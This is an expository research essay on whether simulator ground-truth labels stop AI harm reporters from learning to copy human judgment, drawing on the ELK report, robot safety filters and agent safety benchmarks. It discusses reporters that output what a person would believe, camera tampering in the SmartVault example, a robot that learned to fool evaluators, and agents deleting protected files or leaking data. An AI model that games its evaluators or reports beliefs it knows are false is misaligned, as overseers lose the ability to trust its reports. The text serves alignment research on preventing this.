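# Whether Simulator Ground Truth Prevents Harm Reporters from Copying Human Judgment

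## Harm reporters, simulator labels and the human-simulator failure

A harm reporter is a component of an AI system that reports whether a specified harm will occur if the system carries out a given plan. The reporter has no direct access to the world. Its input is the internal state of a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen after a sequence of actions. Engineers want harm reporters because a capable system may choose plans that people cannot follow step by step, and because the predicted camera footage of a plan can look fine when the outcome is terrible. Training a reporter is difficult because, if people supply the correct answers, it may learn to output what a person would believe about the plan, which is not always what the world model represents as true. One proposed remedy is to take the answers from a simulator, software that generates an artificial environment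 and stores its full state, including what no camera shows.

### World model, latent state, reporter

Robotics already has simple versions of all these parts. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a world model with three components. An encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state. A transition model computes the next latent state from the last few latent states and actions, and repeating this step simulates a plan without moving the robot. A decoder turns latent states back into images. They then train a small neural network with a single output on the latent state. This network is a very simple harm reporter, with one harm and one fixed question. An output of zero or below counts as a failure. In one task, a humanoid robot has to put an apple in a bowl, and failure means that its hand touches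 the bowl.

The standard thought experiment requires much more. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond, which the owner watches through a camera, and it has too many actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The AI considers many action sequences, uses a world model (called the "predictor" in the report) to forecast what the camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose forecast footage would look good to human evaluators. Some of those sequences protect the diamond. Others replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. These plans all look alike on video, so a search for good-looking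 footage does not separate them.

Yet the world model probably contains the missing fact, because it had to compute the effect of the tampering to forecast correctly that the camera would keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the world model, the reporter, which shares the computation behind the forecast and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is their name for the problem of getting the reporter to answer from the information in the world model, even where its trainers cannot check the answers.

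### Two reporters, two Bayes nets

To show how a reporter can go wrong, the ELK report assumes for simplicity that the world model and the human labellers each reason by doing inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The world model's net contains the first and second parts of the video, the planned actions, and many other variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room and the voltage on a wire. The model sets the first part of the video and the actions to their known values, computes the joint distribution of everything else, and outputs its distribution over the second part. The human net has different variables. A labeller sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers values for the rest of the human net, and answers using the variables the question concerns.

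Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could connect these nets. The *direct translator* fills in each human variable by applying some function to the world model's variables. Suppose the world model has a separate variable for what is at every position in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator goes through the positions, finds the diamond and sets the human variable to match. The *human simulator* takes only the videos and the actions from the world model. It then repeats the labeller's inference on them and outputs the conclusion that a person would have reached. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with simulation software.)

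In symbols, let $z$ be the latent state, $v_1$ and $a$ the first video and the actions, $\hat v_2(z)$ the forecast video and $q$ the question. Then

$$R_{\text{direct}}(q,z) = T_q(z), \qquad R_{\text{human}}(q,z) = H_q\big(v_1, a, \hat v_2(z)\big),$$

where $T_q$ translates the world model's variables into an answer and $H_q$ is the human inference procedure. The diamond's real whereabouts affect the human simulator's answer only so far as they show up in the actions or on video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, its write-up of a 2022 contest for solutions, illustrates this with a pair of cases. In one the diamond is safe; in the other a thief has stolen it and a hacked camera shows identical footage. Asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the human simulator answers yes both times, while the direct translator answers yes and then no.

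An appendix to the ELK report removes most of the problem's vagueness by restating it in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The world model assigns a probability to every possible history of the grid. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that has five cells and moves diagonally. The question is how likely this object is to be at a given place and time. The direct translator looks up the object's cell pattern and adds up the probabilities of all histories that have the pattern at that place and time. The human simulator converts each history into block counts, works out what a person would infer from them, and averages the results.

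### Why human labels do not separate them

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases in which people are sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI system might operate the vault and tamper with cameras so clumsily that any labeller would notice. The labellers then get every case right, and so do both the direct translator and the human simulator, because what people believe in these cases is true. The two reporters therefore have the same training loss. They give different answers only later, when a stronger system finds a plan that people cannot see through, and by then nobody has a label that would expose the difference. A developer who has ended up with the human simulator still has a search that rewards plans for fooling the camera and a reporter that calls those plans safe.

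Labelling mistakes make the problem worse by favouring the human simulator. Suppose the labellers were fooled in ten of 10,000 training cases. A perfect direct translator disagrees with those ten labels and so incurs training loss that a perfect human simulator avoids by reproducing the mistakes. This applies only to systematic mistakes, since no reporter can learn to copy random ones. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They show that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that remains optimal under all changes to its environment gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator could also be a program. Real reporters are not optimal in that sense, so a handful of errors need not turn them into simulators. Christiano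 and colleagues expect that if 10,000 examples were enough to learn honest reporting, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be harmless.

They worry more about the tie, where two reporters have equal loss and the outcome depends on which one the learning procedure finds more easily. The Game of Life example shows that this can be the reporter that copies the person, even though the direct translator needs no complete model of human reasoning. The translator has to store the whole cell pattern of each object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells, whereas the rules people use to reason about those objects grow more slowly. With large enough objects, copying the person is the simpler program. The example is constructed, and it leaves open how often training a real network would end this way.

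The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* attributes the human-simulator failure to the reporter's structure, because the reporter works out answers itself, roughly as a person would, instead of using the world model's knowledge. This can happen even if the reporter isn't trying to please anyone. On the post's account, a reporter that reasons for itself in a quite inhuman way could be nearly as bad, which matters once the labels no longer come from humans.

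### Taking the label from the simulator

The underlying problem, as Friedl and colleagues point out, is that developers cannot give feedback that depends directly on variables they do not observe. This restriction does not apply in a simulation. A simulation of a vault stores the diamond's coordinates even when the simulated camera does not show them, so a short program can check after each run whether the diamond is in the room. The result becomes the training label, and no person judges the individual case. The ELK report briefly acknowledges that ground-truth labels would help, and entrants to ARC's contest proposed getting them from simulations, but ARC doubted that honest reporting learned in simulation would carry over to the real world.

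The reporter's input stays as it was. If $s$ is the full simulator state and $g$ is the rule that turns it into a label, training looks for the reporter $R$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell\big(R(z),\, g(s)\big)\,\big],$$

where $\ell$ penalizes disagreement between answer and label. The state $s$ appears only on the label side. Training on human labels has the same form, with the labeller's verdict in place of $g(s)$.

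This is different from letting the reporter read the simulator state, which would mean training some $R(z,s)$. The simplest way for such a reporter to get the label is to apply the rule $g$ to $s$ and ignore $z$. It could score perfectly that way without learning to read the latent state, and it would then be useless outside the simulator, where there is no $s$. The hazard is well known in robotics, where *privileged information* means variables that a simulator exposes and a physical robot cannot measure. The textbook-style survey *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) includes a warning against accidentally feeding such variables to a policy that won't have them on the robot.

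Privileged inputs can properly be used in components that run only during training. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), for example, a critic network receives the environment state so that it can evaluate actions more accurately, while the policy trained on those evaluations receives only what it will observe when deployed. A harm reporter, unlike the critic, has to run where no simulator state exists, so it cannot take that state as input.

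Current work on robot safety separates labels from inputs this way. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) trains filters that accept or refuse a robot's next action. The label, computed offline from a completed run, records whether a backup controller could still keep the system safe after that action. At run time, the filter receives only a latent state and the proposed action, not an estimate of the true state. If the world model stays fixed, training on such labels adds no information to the latent state and can only affect which parts of that state the reporter learns to use.

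The timing of the label also matters, because a plan's outcome may be uncertain. A world model that correctly forecasts a 10% chance of theft should not count as wrong when the theft happens. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues train the reporter on a latent state that the model infers afterwards, from video of both the start and the outcome. The latent state and the label then describe the same run. This works whether the label comes from a person or a program.

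### The worst-case standard

Engineers and alignment theorists define success for a reporter differently. Mootz and colleagues set their filter's threshold using unsafe actions held back from training, so that the probability of accepting a new unsafe action is no higher than a small value they choose. This guarantee covers what usually happens, and it assumes that the new action is statistically interchangeable with the held-back ones, which roughly means that they all come from the same distribution.

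ARC's standard is much stricter, and Christiano and colleagues describe it as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which it might fail, including how the world model works internally. The builder specifies the reporter that training should produce in that situation, and the breaker responds with a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may still argue that the scenario is incoherent or implausible. If that argument fails, the strategy fails too, even if no one has estimated how often such a scenario would arise. The bad reporter's answer must be unambiguously wrong about something concrete, such as a missing diamond, and the model must have understood the question and known the answer was wrong. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) also rules out a method if there is a plausible story in which it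 is uncompetitive, just as he would if there were one in which it is unsafe.

By this standard, the human simulator defeats training on human labels even if nobody shows that gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, would find it. Christiano and colleagues agree with sceptics that no real network reasons by tidy inference in a Bayes net. They reply that some part of a real network might do something similar, and that a method that fails in the simple case is unlikely to work in a messier one. This seems a fair defence of using counterexamples, although a counterexample shows only that a strategy can fail and not how likely it is to fail.

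ARC wants so much because a technique that works on human-level systems may break soon afterwards, with little warning. Planning is another reason, because a planner that searches a vast number of action sequences for good-looking results does not draw its plans from the distribution on which engineers calibrated the filter. If a rare plan fools the reporter, the search may well find it, and the statistical guarantee no longer applies. ARC's later research has nonetheless given averages a larger role. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a programme for estimating the probability of catastrophic failure from a network's weights. Its central principle concerns accuracy averaged over random networks, although the estimates are ultimately meant to withstand adversarial pressure.

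A training method that ARC's breaker defeats could still be the best one available for a warehouse robot, so a verdict on simulator labels depends partly on whether a method must withstand the breaker or only be better than the alternatives. Under either standard, we need to know whether simulator labels remove the human simulator and what kind of reporter training produces in its place.

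## Writing a harm label from simulator state

In the apple-and-bowl task, harm means that the robot's hand is touching the bowl. A physics engine already computes contacts to move the bodies, so the programmer only has to look up that pair of objects at every time step and record a yes or a no. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the condition that counts as harm and then getting a classifier to recover the answer from the latent state.

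### From a rule to a classifier

Let $g(s_t)$ equal 1 if the simulator state $s_t$ at time $t$ meets the rule's definition of harm, and 0 otherwise. At the same moment, the simulator renders a camera image, which the encoder turns into a latent state $z_t$. Every moment of a run therefore yields a training pair, $(z_t, g(s_t))$, and generating more pairs takes only computing time.

Tabbara and colleagues fit their single-output network $h$ to such pairs with a hinge loss. Under their convention that a score of zero or below means failure, the loss is

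$$\mathcal{L}_h=\sum_{t:\,g(s_t)=0}\max\big(0,\ \alpha-h(z_t)\big)\;+\sum_{t:\,g(s_t)=1}\max\big(0,\ \alpha+h(z_t)\big).$$

The formula printed in the paper swaps the two groups. With that corrected, the loss is zero for a harmless moment that scores at least $\alpha$ and for a harmful one that scores at most $-\alpha$. Otherwise, it rises linearly with the distance from that threshold. With $\alpha=1$, a harmless moment that scores 0.3 has a loss of 0.7, and a harmful moment with the same score has a loss of 1.3. Without the margin, the network could bring this loss to zero by outputting zero everywhere. A second term penalizes $h$ when its slope between failure and non-failure states departs from a target value, which smooths the score near the boundary.

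A rule can also label a whole run at once. *FARM* (Pei, Luo et al., 2026) trains a failure detector on simulated robot tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. It labels every moment of a failed run "failure", including the opening moments, before anything has gone wrong. Early moments of successful and failed runs can look much alike, so the best the detector can do there is output the probability that such a start ends in failure. A harm reporter's task is closer to this kind of prediction than to detecting a contact in progress. Labeling whole runs also creates a new shortcut for the detector, because a run's length can reveal how it ended. *FARM* therefore cuts all runs of a task to the same length.

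### Four simulators

Tabbara and colleagues wrote rules for four environments and had to make sure that the data contained failures. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they added noise to the following car's controller so that it would sometimes crash. In Safety Gymnasium, they trained the driver to reach its goal with no penalty for hitting things. The correlations below are between the classifier's score and the ground truth, and they cover several image encoders, some frozen and some adjusted during training.

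| Environment | Rule for failure | Episodes | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill: humanoid puts an apple in a bowl | Hand touches the bowl | 3,000 | mostly 0.44–0.62 |
| Dubins car: constant speed, two obstacles, seen from above | Distance to the nearest obstacle | 2,000 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Safety Gymnasium CarGoal: car drives to a goal | Collision with a hazard, from simulated lidar | 2,000 | 0.79–0.93 |
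| CARLA: car follows another car through a town | Two vehicles collide | 2,000 | 0.24–0.60 |

The gap between the Dubins car and CARLA is large, but the rows do not all use the same kind of ground truth. Tabbara and colleagues correlate the score with distance to the obstacle where the simulator supplies it, and with the yes-or-no label elsewhere. A score that varies smoothly cannot correlate perfectly with a label that takes only two values. This must account for some of the shortfall in ManiSkill, where only contact labels exist, and may account for some of it in CARLA.

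I doubt that the difference in labels explains the whole gap in scores. The choice of encoder and training method also matters a great deal. Within CARLA, where the labels stay the same, one encoder scores 0.238 when frozen and 0.600 after adjustment, while another drops from 0.556 to 0.428. Harm is also harder to detect from a windshield camera in traffic than from an overhead view of two obstacles.

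### A good classifier can make a poor filter

A safety filter has a harder job than the classifier. The classifier says whether the current state is a failure, whereas the filter has to know whether failure is still avoidable. A car heading for a wall at full speed, one metre away, has not crashed, and a classifier that calls the state safe is correct. A filter should have stepped in earlier. Tabbara and colleagues compute this with a value function,

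$$V(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. The value of a state is the lowest score the system will meet if it acts as well as it can from there on. A negative value means that a failure is coming whatever the system does.

The encoder with the best classifier often did not give the best filter. In ManiSkill, after adjustment, the DINO encoder reached a correlation of 0.617 and its compact variant, DINO-CLS, only 0.449. But the robot entered failure states 4.62 times per episode with the DINO filter and 0.42 times with the DINO-CLS filter. Without a filter it entered them 4.98 times, so the DINO filter barely reduced failures. In CarGoal, the VC1 encoder had a lower correlation than DINO (0.789 against 0.927) but gave the filter with the fewest violations. That filter was also very cautious, and the car reached its goal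 in only 24% of episodes.

Tabbara and colleagues suspect that DINO's latent state, which has about 75,000 numbers, is too large for learning a value function. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points to another possible cause. A classifier's score tends to change almost instantly at the edge of the failure set, and the paper proves that the bound on the value function's steepness grows in proportion to the score's steepness. A network then has to learn a nearly discontinuous function. If this is the cause, a programmer can help by using a distance as the label instead of a yes or no, which a simulator that stores positions can supply. Tabbara and colleagues train the filter directly on the distance wherever they have one.

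### Reading a frozen world model or reshaping it

A developer has to decide which parts of the system to train on the labels. They can train only the reporter and keep the world model frozen, or they can let the loss update the world model too, which changes what the latent state contains.

*FARM* is a clear example of the frozen approach. Its readout has 33,985 adjustable parameters, very few for a network of this kind, and sits on a pretrained robot world model that never changes. In tests on runs held out from training, a randomly chosen failed run received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one about 86% of the time. When Pei and colleagues attached a readout to the inputs of the prediction network instead of its final layer, the figure was still 83%. Most of the signal was therefore available before the model had predicted anything, so the 86% figure is weaker evidence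 than it seems that the model's predictions hold information about failure.

Mootz and colleagues compare the frozen approach with two alternatives. In joint training, the label loss also updates the world model. In the other design, a separate encoder learns from the safety labels alone. In their test, a planner steers a ball through a simulated maze with one block at a random position. The block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed, so a filter can react to it only if the encoder retains information about it.

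Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is safe in one scene and causes a contact in the other. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The filter on the frozen world model distinguished the scenes in none of the pairs, the filter on the world model trained with the labels did so in 10%, and the filter on the separate encoder did so in 86%. The separate encoder's filter also refused about half as many safe actions as the others. With it, the planner reached 72% of its reachable goals, the same share as with no filter, compared with 39% using the frozen model's filter and 32% using the jointly trained model's.

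Training the world model on the labels helped surprisingly little here. However, the experiment covers only one maze, with one training run for each of the two world models and a single fixed weight on the label loss. A heavier weight might have changed the result. Latent states that lack the needed information are a separate problem. The separate encoder succeeded, but it works directly from the camera images and uses nothing from the world model. That is fine for a robot, but it doesn't solve the ELK problem, which arises because the world model may contain information about tampering that the footage doesn't reveal.

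Joint training has a milder form of the same defect. The labels may cause the latent state to carry a new "harm" signal that the prediction network never uses. The reporter can then be accurate on the training runs without reporting anything that the model uses to make forecasts. Freezing the model prevents this, although the reporter may still combine the existing signals badly.

When Tabbara and colleagues let the filter's training adjust the image encoders, violations fell in 16 of 18 comparisons, but the transition model, trained on the old latent states, no longer fitted the new ones. They could still judge the present image and a proposed action. But they could not run the plan forward and judge the predicted states, which a harm reporter needs, without retraining the transition model.

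### Errors in the rule

A labeling program applies its rule consistently even when the rule is wrong. In the maze experiment, each action consists of five pushes on the ball, and a hazard is any contact during the pushes or the braking that follows. Mootz and colleagues trained all their encoders and classifiers on labels that left out contacts during the pushes, so a ball that hit the block while being pushed and then braked cleanly counted as safe. They corrected the rule for the evaluation but did not retrain.

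The missing contacts were absent from the same phase of every action, unlike a tired labeller's random mistakes, so a capable reporter can learn the pattern. Replacing human labellers with programs reduces the number of errors, but nearly all the remaining ones are systematic.

Other errors come from what the rule leaves out. The CARLA rule counts only collisions between two vehicles, so driving into a wall is not a failure. The ManiSkill rule counts a gentle brush against the bowl as a failure but does not count a dropped apple. Both choices were reasonable for the experiments, but a classifier trained on either rule would label many accidents safe if a developer used it as a general harm reporter, and more data from the same rule would not fix this. A rule also cannot cover objects that the simulator does not model. The Dubins car drives in a plane with two obstacles and no people, so its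 rule cannot cover hitting a pedestrian.

### Where human judgment comes back in

Someone still has to decide what counts as harm. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot heat a pan of wax and labelled the wax overheated when the average brightness in an infrared image passed 0.75, equivalent to about 72°C. In a second task, the robot poured from an opaque bottle, and they counted more than five visible grains of rice as a spill. These were real robots, with sensors and images in place of simulator state, but a programmer who can read the exact temperature from a simulator's memory still has to judge how hot is too hot.

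Sometimes the limit depends on who is using the robot. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AnySafe* that safety filters usually fix the definition of failure at training time, but a person may want part of a table kept clear today and use it to collect clutter tomorrow. In their system, the user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid, and the filter treats sufficiently similar latent states as failures. The similarity threshold comes from example pairs that reflect the user's sense of which situations are alike.

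A hacked camera in the SmartVault can fool someone labelling footage, but a programmer who writes "the diamond's coordinates lie inside the room" is only deciding what the question means. The programmer can still get the meaning wrong. If someone smashes the diamond and the simulator leaves its coordinates unchanged, the rule will report that the diamond is safe. Testing the rule on strange cases can expose this gap without anyone having to see through a deception.

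### Software sandboxes

Language-model agents act by running commands and editing files, so their simulator can be an isolated computer. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) puts agents in containers with a real command line, file system and web browser, plus local copies of workplace websites. Each of the 356 tasks has a Python script that inspects the final files, databases and websites and returns 1 if a specified harm occurred, such as the deletion of a protected file or the posting of confidential data. The gap between simulation and reality is much narrower here than in robotics, because an agent that deletes a file in a container has actually deleted it.

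Good rules were still hard to write. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that they often had to revise a script several times after watching agents, because the agents found unsafe routes that the first version missed. The scripts also cannot detect failed attempts or harm in the content of a text. For these, a language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and gives a verdict.

The two methods often disagree. For o3-mini, an OpenAI model, the language-model judge found unsafe behaviour in 73% of the tasks where the agent got far enough to do harm, while the scripts found it in 32%. For Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic, both methods gave 49%, but in 15% of tasks the judge had passed a run as safe when the script found actual damage. Many of these cases involved security and login details, where the harmful step was small and easy to overlook in a long record. Training a reporter on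 the judge's verdicts would encourage it to miss the same harms.

Later benchmarks divide the work more explicitly. *SABER* (2026), which tests coding agents in project workspaces, combines a rule verdict and a judge verdict as

$$H=H_{\text{rule}}\lor H_{\text{llm}},$$

so a run is harmful if either one flags it, and the judge cannot overturn a violation that the rules have found. The judge is there for cases such as a series of steps that each look harmless and do damage together. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses program checks for violations that show up in commands, results or changes of state, and a language model where someone has to interpret the request or the meaning of an action. This seems the right division for training a reporter as well, provided that the developer keeps the two kinds of label apart. Only the first is a simulator label.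 The second copies the judgment of a model that learned largely from human text.

Even a perfect record of the outcome can omit behavior that a developer wants to call unsafe. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents take proper precautions in long computer tasks. Under its instructions, the evaluator must mark a run unsafe if the agent acted on an unchecked assumption, even a correct one. Two runs can therefore end with identical files but deserve different labels. A rule could flag a missing check in the action log, but someone would first have to specify which checks each task required, as *LPS-Bench* does case by case.

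A sandbox can sometimes replace the reporter. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an experiment in which the system runs a proposed action in a separate copy of the current environment and checks the result against the safety rules before it allows the real action. If an agent is about to publish a document that still contains private details, the trial run reveals the disclosure. There is little reason to use a world model to predict the outcome when the situation is this easy to copy, but copying becomes difficult once the outcome depends on the people who read the document.

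### Harms that need a simulated person

Contact, temperature and file deletion are good variables to build labels from because the simulator updates them by physical or computational laws, and someone can check those laws against the real thing with a thermometer or a test file. The simulator has no such variable for distress, deception or loss of trust unless a programmer invents one.

Deception, for example, can mean that an agent says something false and a person comes to believe it. A program can easily check whether the statement is false by comparing it with the simulator state. Checking whether the person believes it requires a simulated person with beliefs and a rule for how reading a message changes them. If the rule makes people credulous, every false message they read counts as deception, but if it makes them sceptical, the same message from the same agent deceives nobody. In both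 cases the label exactly matches the simulated belief, but that belief depends on the programmer's theory of how people read messages.

*OpenAgentSafety* includes simulated colleagues and customers who chat with the agent and sometimes try to manipulate it. Characters driven by a language model behave far more richly than characters that follow hand-written rules, but they make labelling harder because the simulator doesn't record what they believe or feel. A developer who asked the character, or asked another model to judge the conversation, would be collecting human-like opinions again. Reading the character's beliefs from its activations would raise the ELK problem again, with the character in place of the world model.

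A simulator's state can establish the event that usually precedes a harm, but not the harm itself. *OpenAgentSafety* includes one example scenario in which an agent copies employees' addresses and social security numbers to a public directory, and another in which it sends abusive messages to staff. A script can check whether the numbers are in the directory or whether a message reached an inbox. But someone has to read the message to judge whether it was abusive, and only the recipient can report how much it hurt.

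## What true labels do to the incentive to copy human judgment

With human labels, the best a developer can hope for is a tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. With a ground-truth label, Christiano and colleagues remark, "we'd be in better shape", because trainers could use scenes that people misread and still reward the correct answer. The argument for simulator labels, written out in full, has four premises:

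1. The simulator label correctly states whether the harm occurred in the simulated world.
2. The training set contains scenes in which a person who saw the footage and the planned actions would be wrong about the harm.
3. In those scenes the latent state contains the truth, so the direct translator answers correctly and the human simulator gives the person's mistaken answer.
4. Training favours the reporter with the lower loss.

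Training therefore favours the direct translator over the human simulator. Premise 1 is only as reliable as the labelling rule. Premise 3 fails when a trick also causes an error in the world model, because both reporters are then wrong and the scene favours neither. Premise 2 is the one a developer can easily overlook, because a simulator produces correct labels whether or not a person would have misjudged the scene.

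### How large the advantage is

Suppose a developer generates 10,000 simulated scenes, 500 of which would fool a person watching the camera. The direct translator is right in every scene, the human simulator reproduces the person's belief in every scene, and both answer with 99% confidence. Log loss, a standard penalty for answers given as probabilities, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to the label. An answer that agrees with the label costs $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.010$, and one that disagrees costs $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.605$. Under simulator labels, the human simulator's mean loss is therefore

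$$0.95 \times 0.010 + 0.05 \times 4.605 \approx 0.240.$$

| Scenes that fool people | Source of labels | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Simulator state | 0.010 | 0.240 |
| 500 | Human | 0.240 | 0.010 |
| 10 | Simulator state | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 10 | Human | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 0 | Either | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If a fraction $f$ of the scenes fool people and both reporters answer with confidence $p$, the gap is $f\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or about $4.6f$ at 99% confidence. Switching from human labels to simulator labels reverses the sign of the gap. If no scenes fool people, there is no gap, so however many scenes there are, labels from simulator state do no more to rule out the human simulator than correct human labels do.

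Cleaning up human labels cannot achieve the same reversal. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that an alternative is better. They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong. A third suggestion is to find the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers in confusing cases, so that someone can relabel or discard them. If these methods removed all 500 mistakes in the example, the reporters would tie at 0.010.

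The human simulator can reduce its loss under simulator labels by hedging. With 500 fooling scenes, answering at 95% confidence lowers its loss from 0.240 to 0.199, which is still about twenty times the direct translator's loss.

With ten fooling scenes the gap is only about 0.005, and other pressures in training could outweigh it. Christiano and colleagues consider training methods that minimize the sum of the loss and a penalty on the reporter, for example on its complexity. Suppose a learner adds the length of the reporter's program to its total loss, with both measured in bits. Over the whole training set, ten fooling scenes add about 66 bits to the human simulator's loss. The human simulator would still have the lower total if its program were nine characters shorter than the direct translator's. With 500 fooling scenes, it would need to be a little over 400 characters shorter. Gradient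 descent doesn't compute this total, but the direct translator's program could plausibly be longer by far more than either figure.

A simulator makes it easy to widen the gap, because each scene that fools humans adds to the total penalty while the two programs stay the same length. The scenes have to vary, though, because if they all rely on a frozen camera, a reporter can copy human judgment everywhere else and add a single exception for frozen cameras.

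### Building scenes that people misread

The difference in loss between the two reporters is much larger when a scene misleads people than when it leaves them unsure. If viewers would put the chance of harm at 50%, so does the human simulator, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, which is 0.683 more than the direct translator's. If viewers would be confidently wrong, the difference is 4.595, nearly seven times as large.

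Hiding the important event is the simplest method. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, used a game engine to make short clips of possible and impossible events, and paid online raters to score how plausible each clip was. In the impossible clips, objects appeared or vanished, changed shape, or jumped from one place to another. Raters made more errors when a screen hid the moment of change:

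| Impossible event | Error rate in plain view | Error rate behind a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Object appears or vanishes | 18% | 30% |
| Object changes shape | 22% | 30% |
| Object jumps | 28% | 47% |

The 47% is close to chance, so many of the hidden jumps probably confused people without giving them a definite false belief. Other errors seem to have come from a habit that a scene-builder could exploit. Riochet and colleagues suspect that raters compared the number of objects at the start and the end, and so missed an object that disappeared behind the screen and later came back.

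Mistakes about hidden objects can also be very regular. In the experiments in *Simulating Human Audiovisual Search Behavior* (2026), people looked for the source of a sound. Their most common errors, 35% of the total, occurred when something blocked their view of the target. They often chose a visible object in the direction of the sound instead. A computer model of the search made the same mistake in every such case. A reporter trained on human labels could learn this pattern too, but training on simulator labels would penalize it.

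Sensor tampering is easy to simulate. The program can keep sending old camera frames while the physics engine moves the diamond out of the room, and the labelling rule will still record the theft because it uses the diamond's current coordinates. Christiano and colleagues list subtler deceptions, such as a camera pointed at a moving picture of a person, or actors trained to look happy. A simulator can reproduce the moving picture fairly easily, but the actors are a problem because the label would depend on a simulated person's mental state.

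In its contest results, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond still in it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt and half a second on the next, getting faster until the tenth, when it goes up entirely between two camera frames. A person watching the video would catch the first nine attempts and miss the tenth. ARC uses the example to discuss a different training method, but the same sequence would also make good training scenes. The simulator label is "stolen" for every attempt, while human belief changes at a point the developer can find by testing.

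The developer can create a convincing fake by swapping the diamond for an object with the same shape and surface but a different identity in the simulator's memory. The training set should also include false alarms, such as a diamond that has rolled out of view but is still in the vault. Otherwise, a reporter could reduce its loss by copying human judgment and reporting a higher chance of harm for scenes that look safe.

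Matched pairs penalize the human simulator even if the developer guesses wrongly about what people will believe. Suppose the footage is identical in two scenes, the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, and the planned actions differ only in ways that people cannot interpret. A human simulator must then give both scenes the same probability of theft, $p$. Its mean loss over the pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln p+\ln(1-p)\big]\ \ge\ \ln 2\approx 0.693,$$

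whatever the value of $p$. The difference between the scenes must also reach the world model, through the actions or another input, or no reporter could tell them apart.

Training can produce tricks that the developer never thought of. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human feedback. It learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the image to help the evaluators judge depth. This made the evaluators harder to fool, whereas a contact label would have made their eyesight irrelevant. A developer could use the same process deliberately by training a simulated agent to win human approval and keeping the runs in which people approve but the simulator state shows harm. These are the scenes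 that a planner searching for good-looking footage is likely to find.

### Checking that the scenes fool people

People may have no trouble with a scene that a computer vision system fails on. *Stranger Things* (2026) tests vision models on rendered scenes in which an object appears without the things that usually surround it. In one comparison, a standard object detector's success at finding the object fell from 98% in typical scenes to 67% in the strangest ones, while the success of human raters who listed everything they could see fell only from 98.3% to 97.3%. Realistic, complicated graphics don't necessarily make a task hard for people either. *IntPhys 2* (2025) uses photorealistic scenes with moving shadows to test whether viewers notice violations of basic physics, and human performance stayed strong in all its conditions.

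A developer therefore needs human raters, and enough of them to judge individual scenes. In *IntPhys 2019*, two people rated each clip. Two raters are enough for comparing averages, but if both are guessing, they will both be wrong a quarter of the time.

Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021) provide a better template in *Physion*. They showed people the first 1.5 seconds of a simulated clip and asked whether two marked objects would touch before everything came to rest. The simulator recorded the correct answer, and the test set had equal numbers of clips with and without contact. They recruited 100 participants for each of eight types of scene, such as falling dominoes or draped cloth, and excluded those who failed attention checks. Average accuracy was 71%, but every type of scene included some clips on which people did significantly worse than chance.

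With 100 raters, 59 wrong answers are enough to reject guessing at the usual 5% level. A developer who screens thousands of scenes should then test the selected ones on new raters, because some scenes will pass by luck.

However, many of the misleading *Physion* clips would be poor training scenes for a harm reporter. They show objects on the brink of falling, or something else unlikely happens after the clip stops. Bear and colleagues point out that people may have correctly judged what would usually happen and been wrong only because the actual outcome was unusual. A world model given only the same opening could be wrong for the same reason, and the direct translator would then be wrong too. In the ELK setting, the labeller sees footage of the outcome and the list of actions, so raters should see both, and a useful scene should still mislead them.

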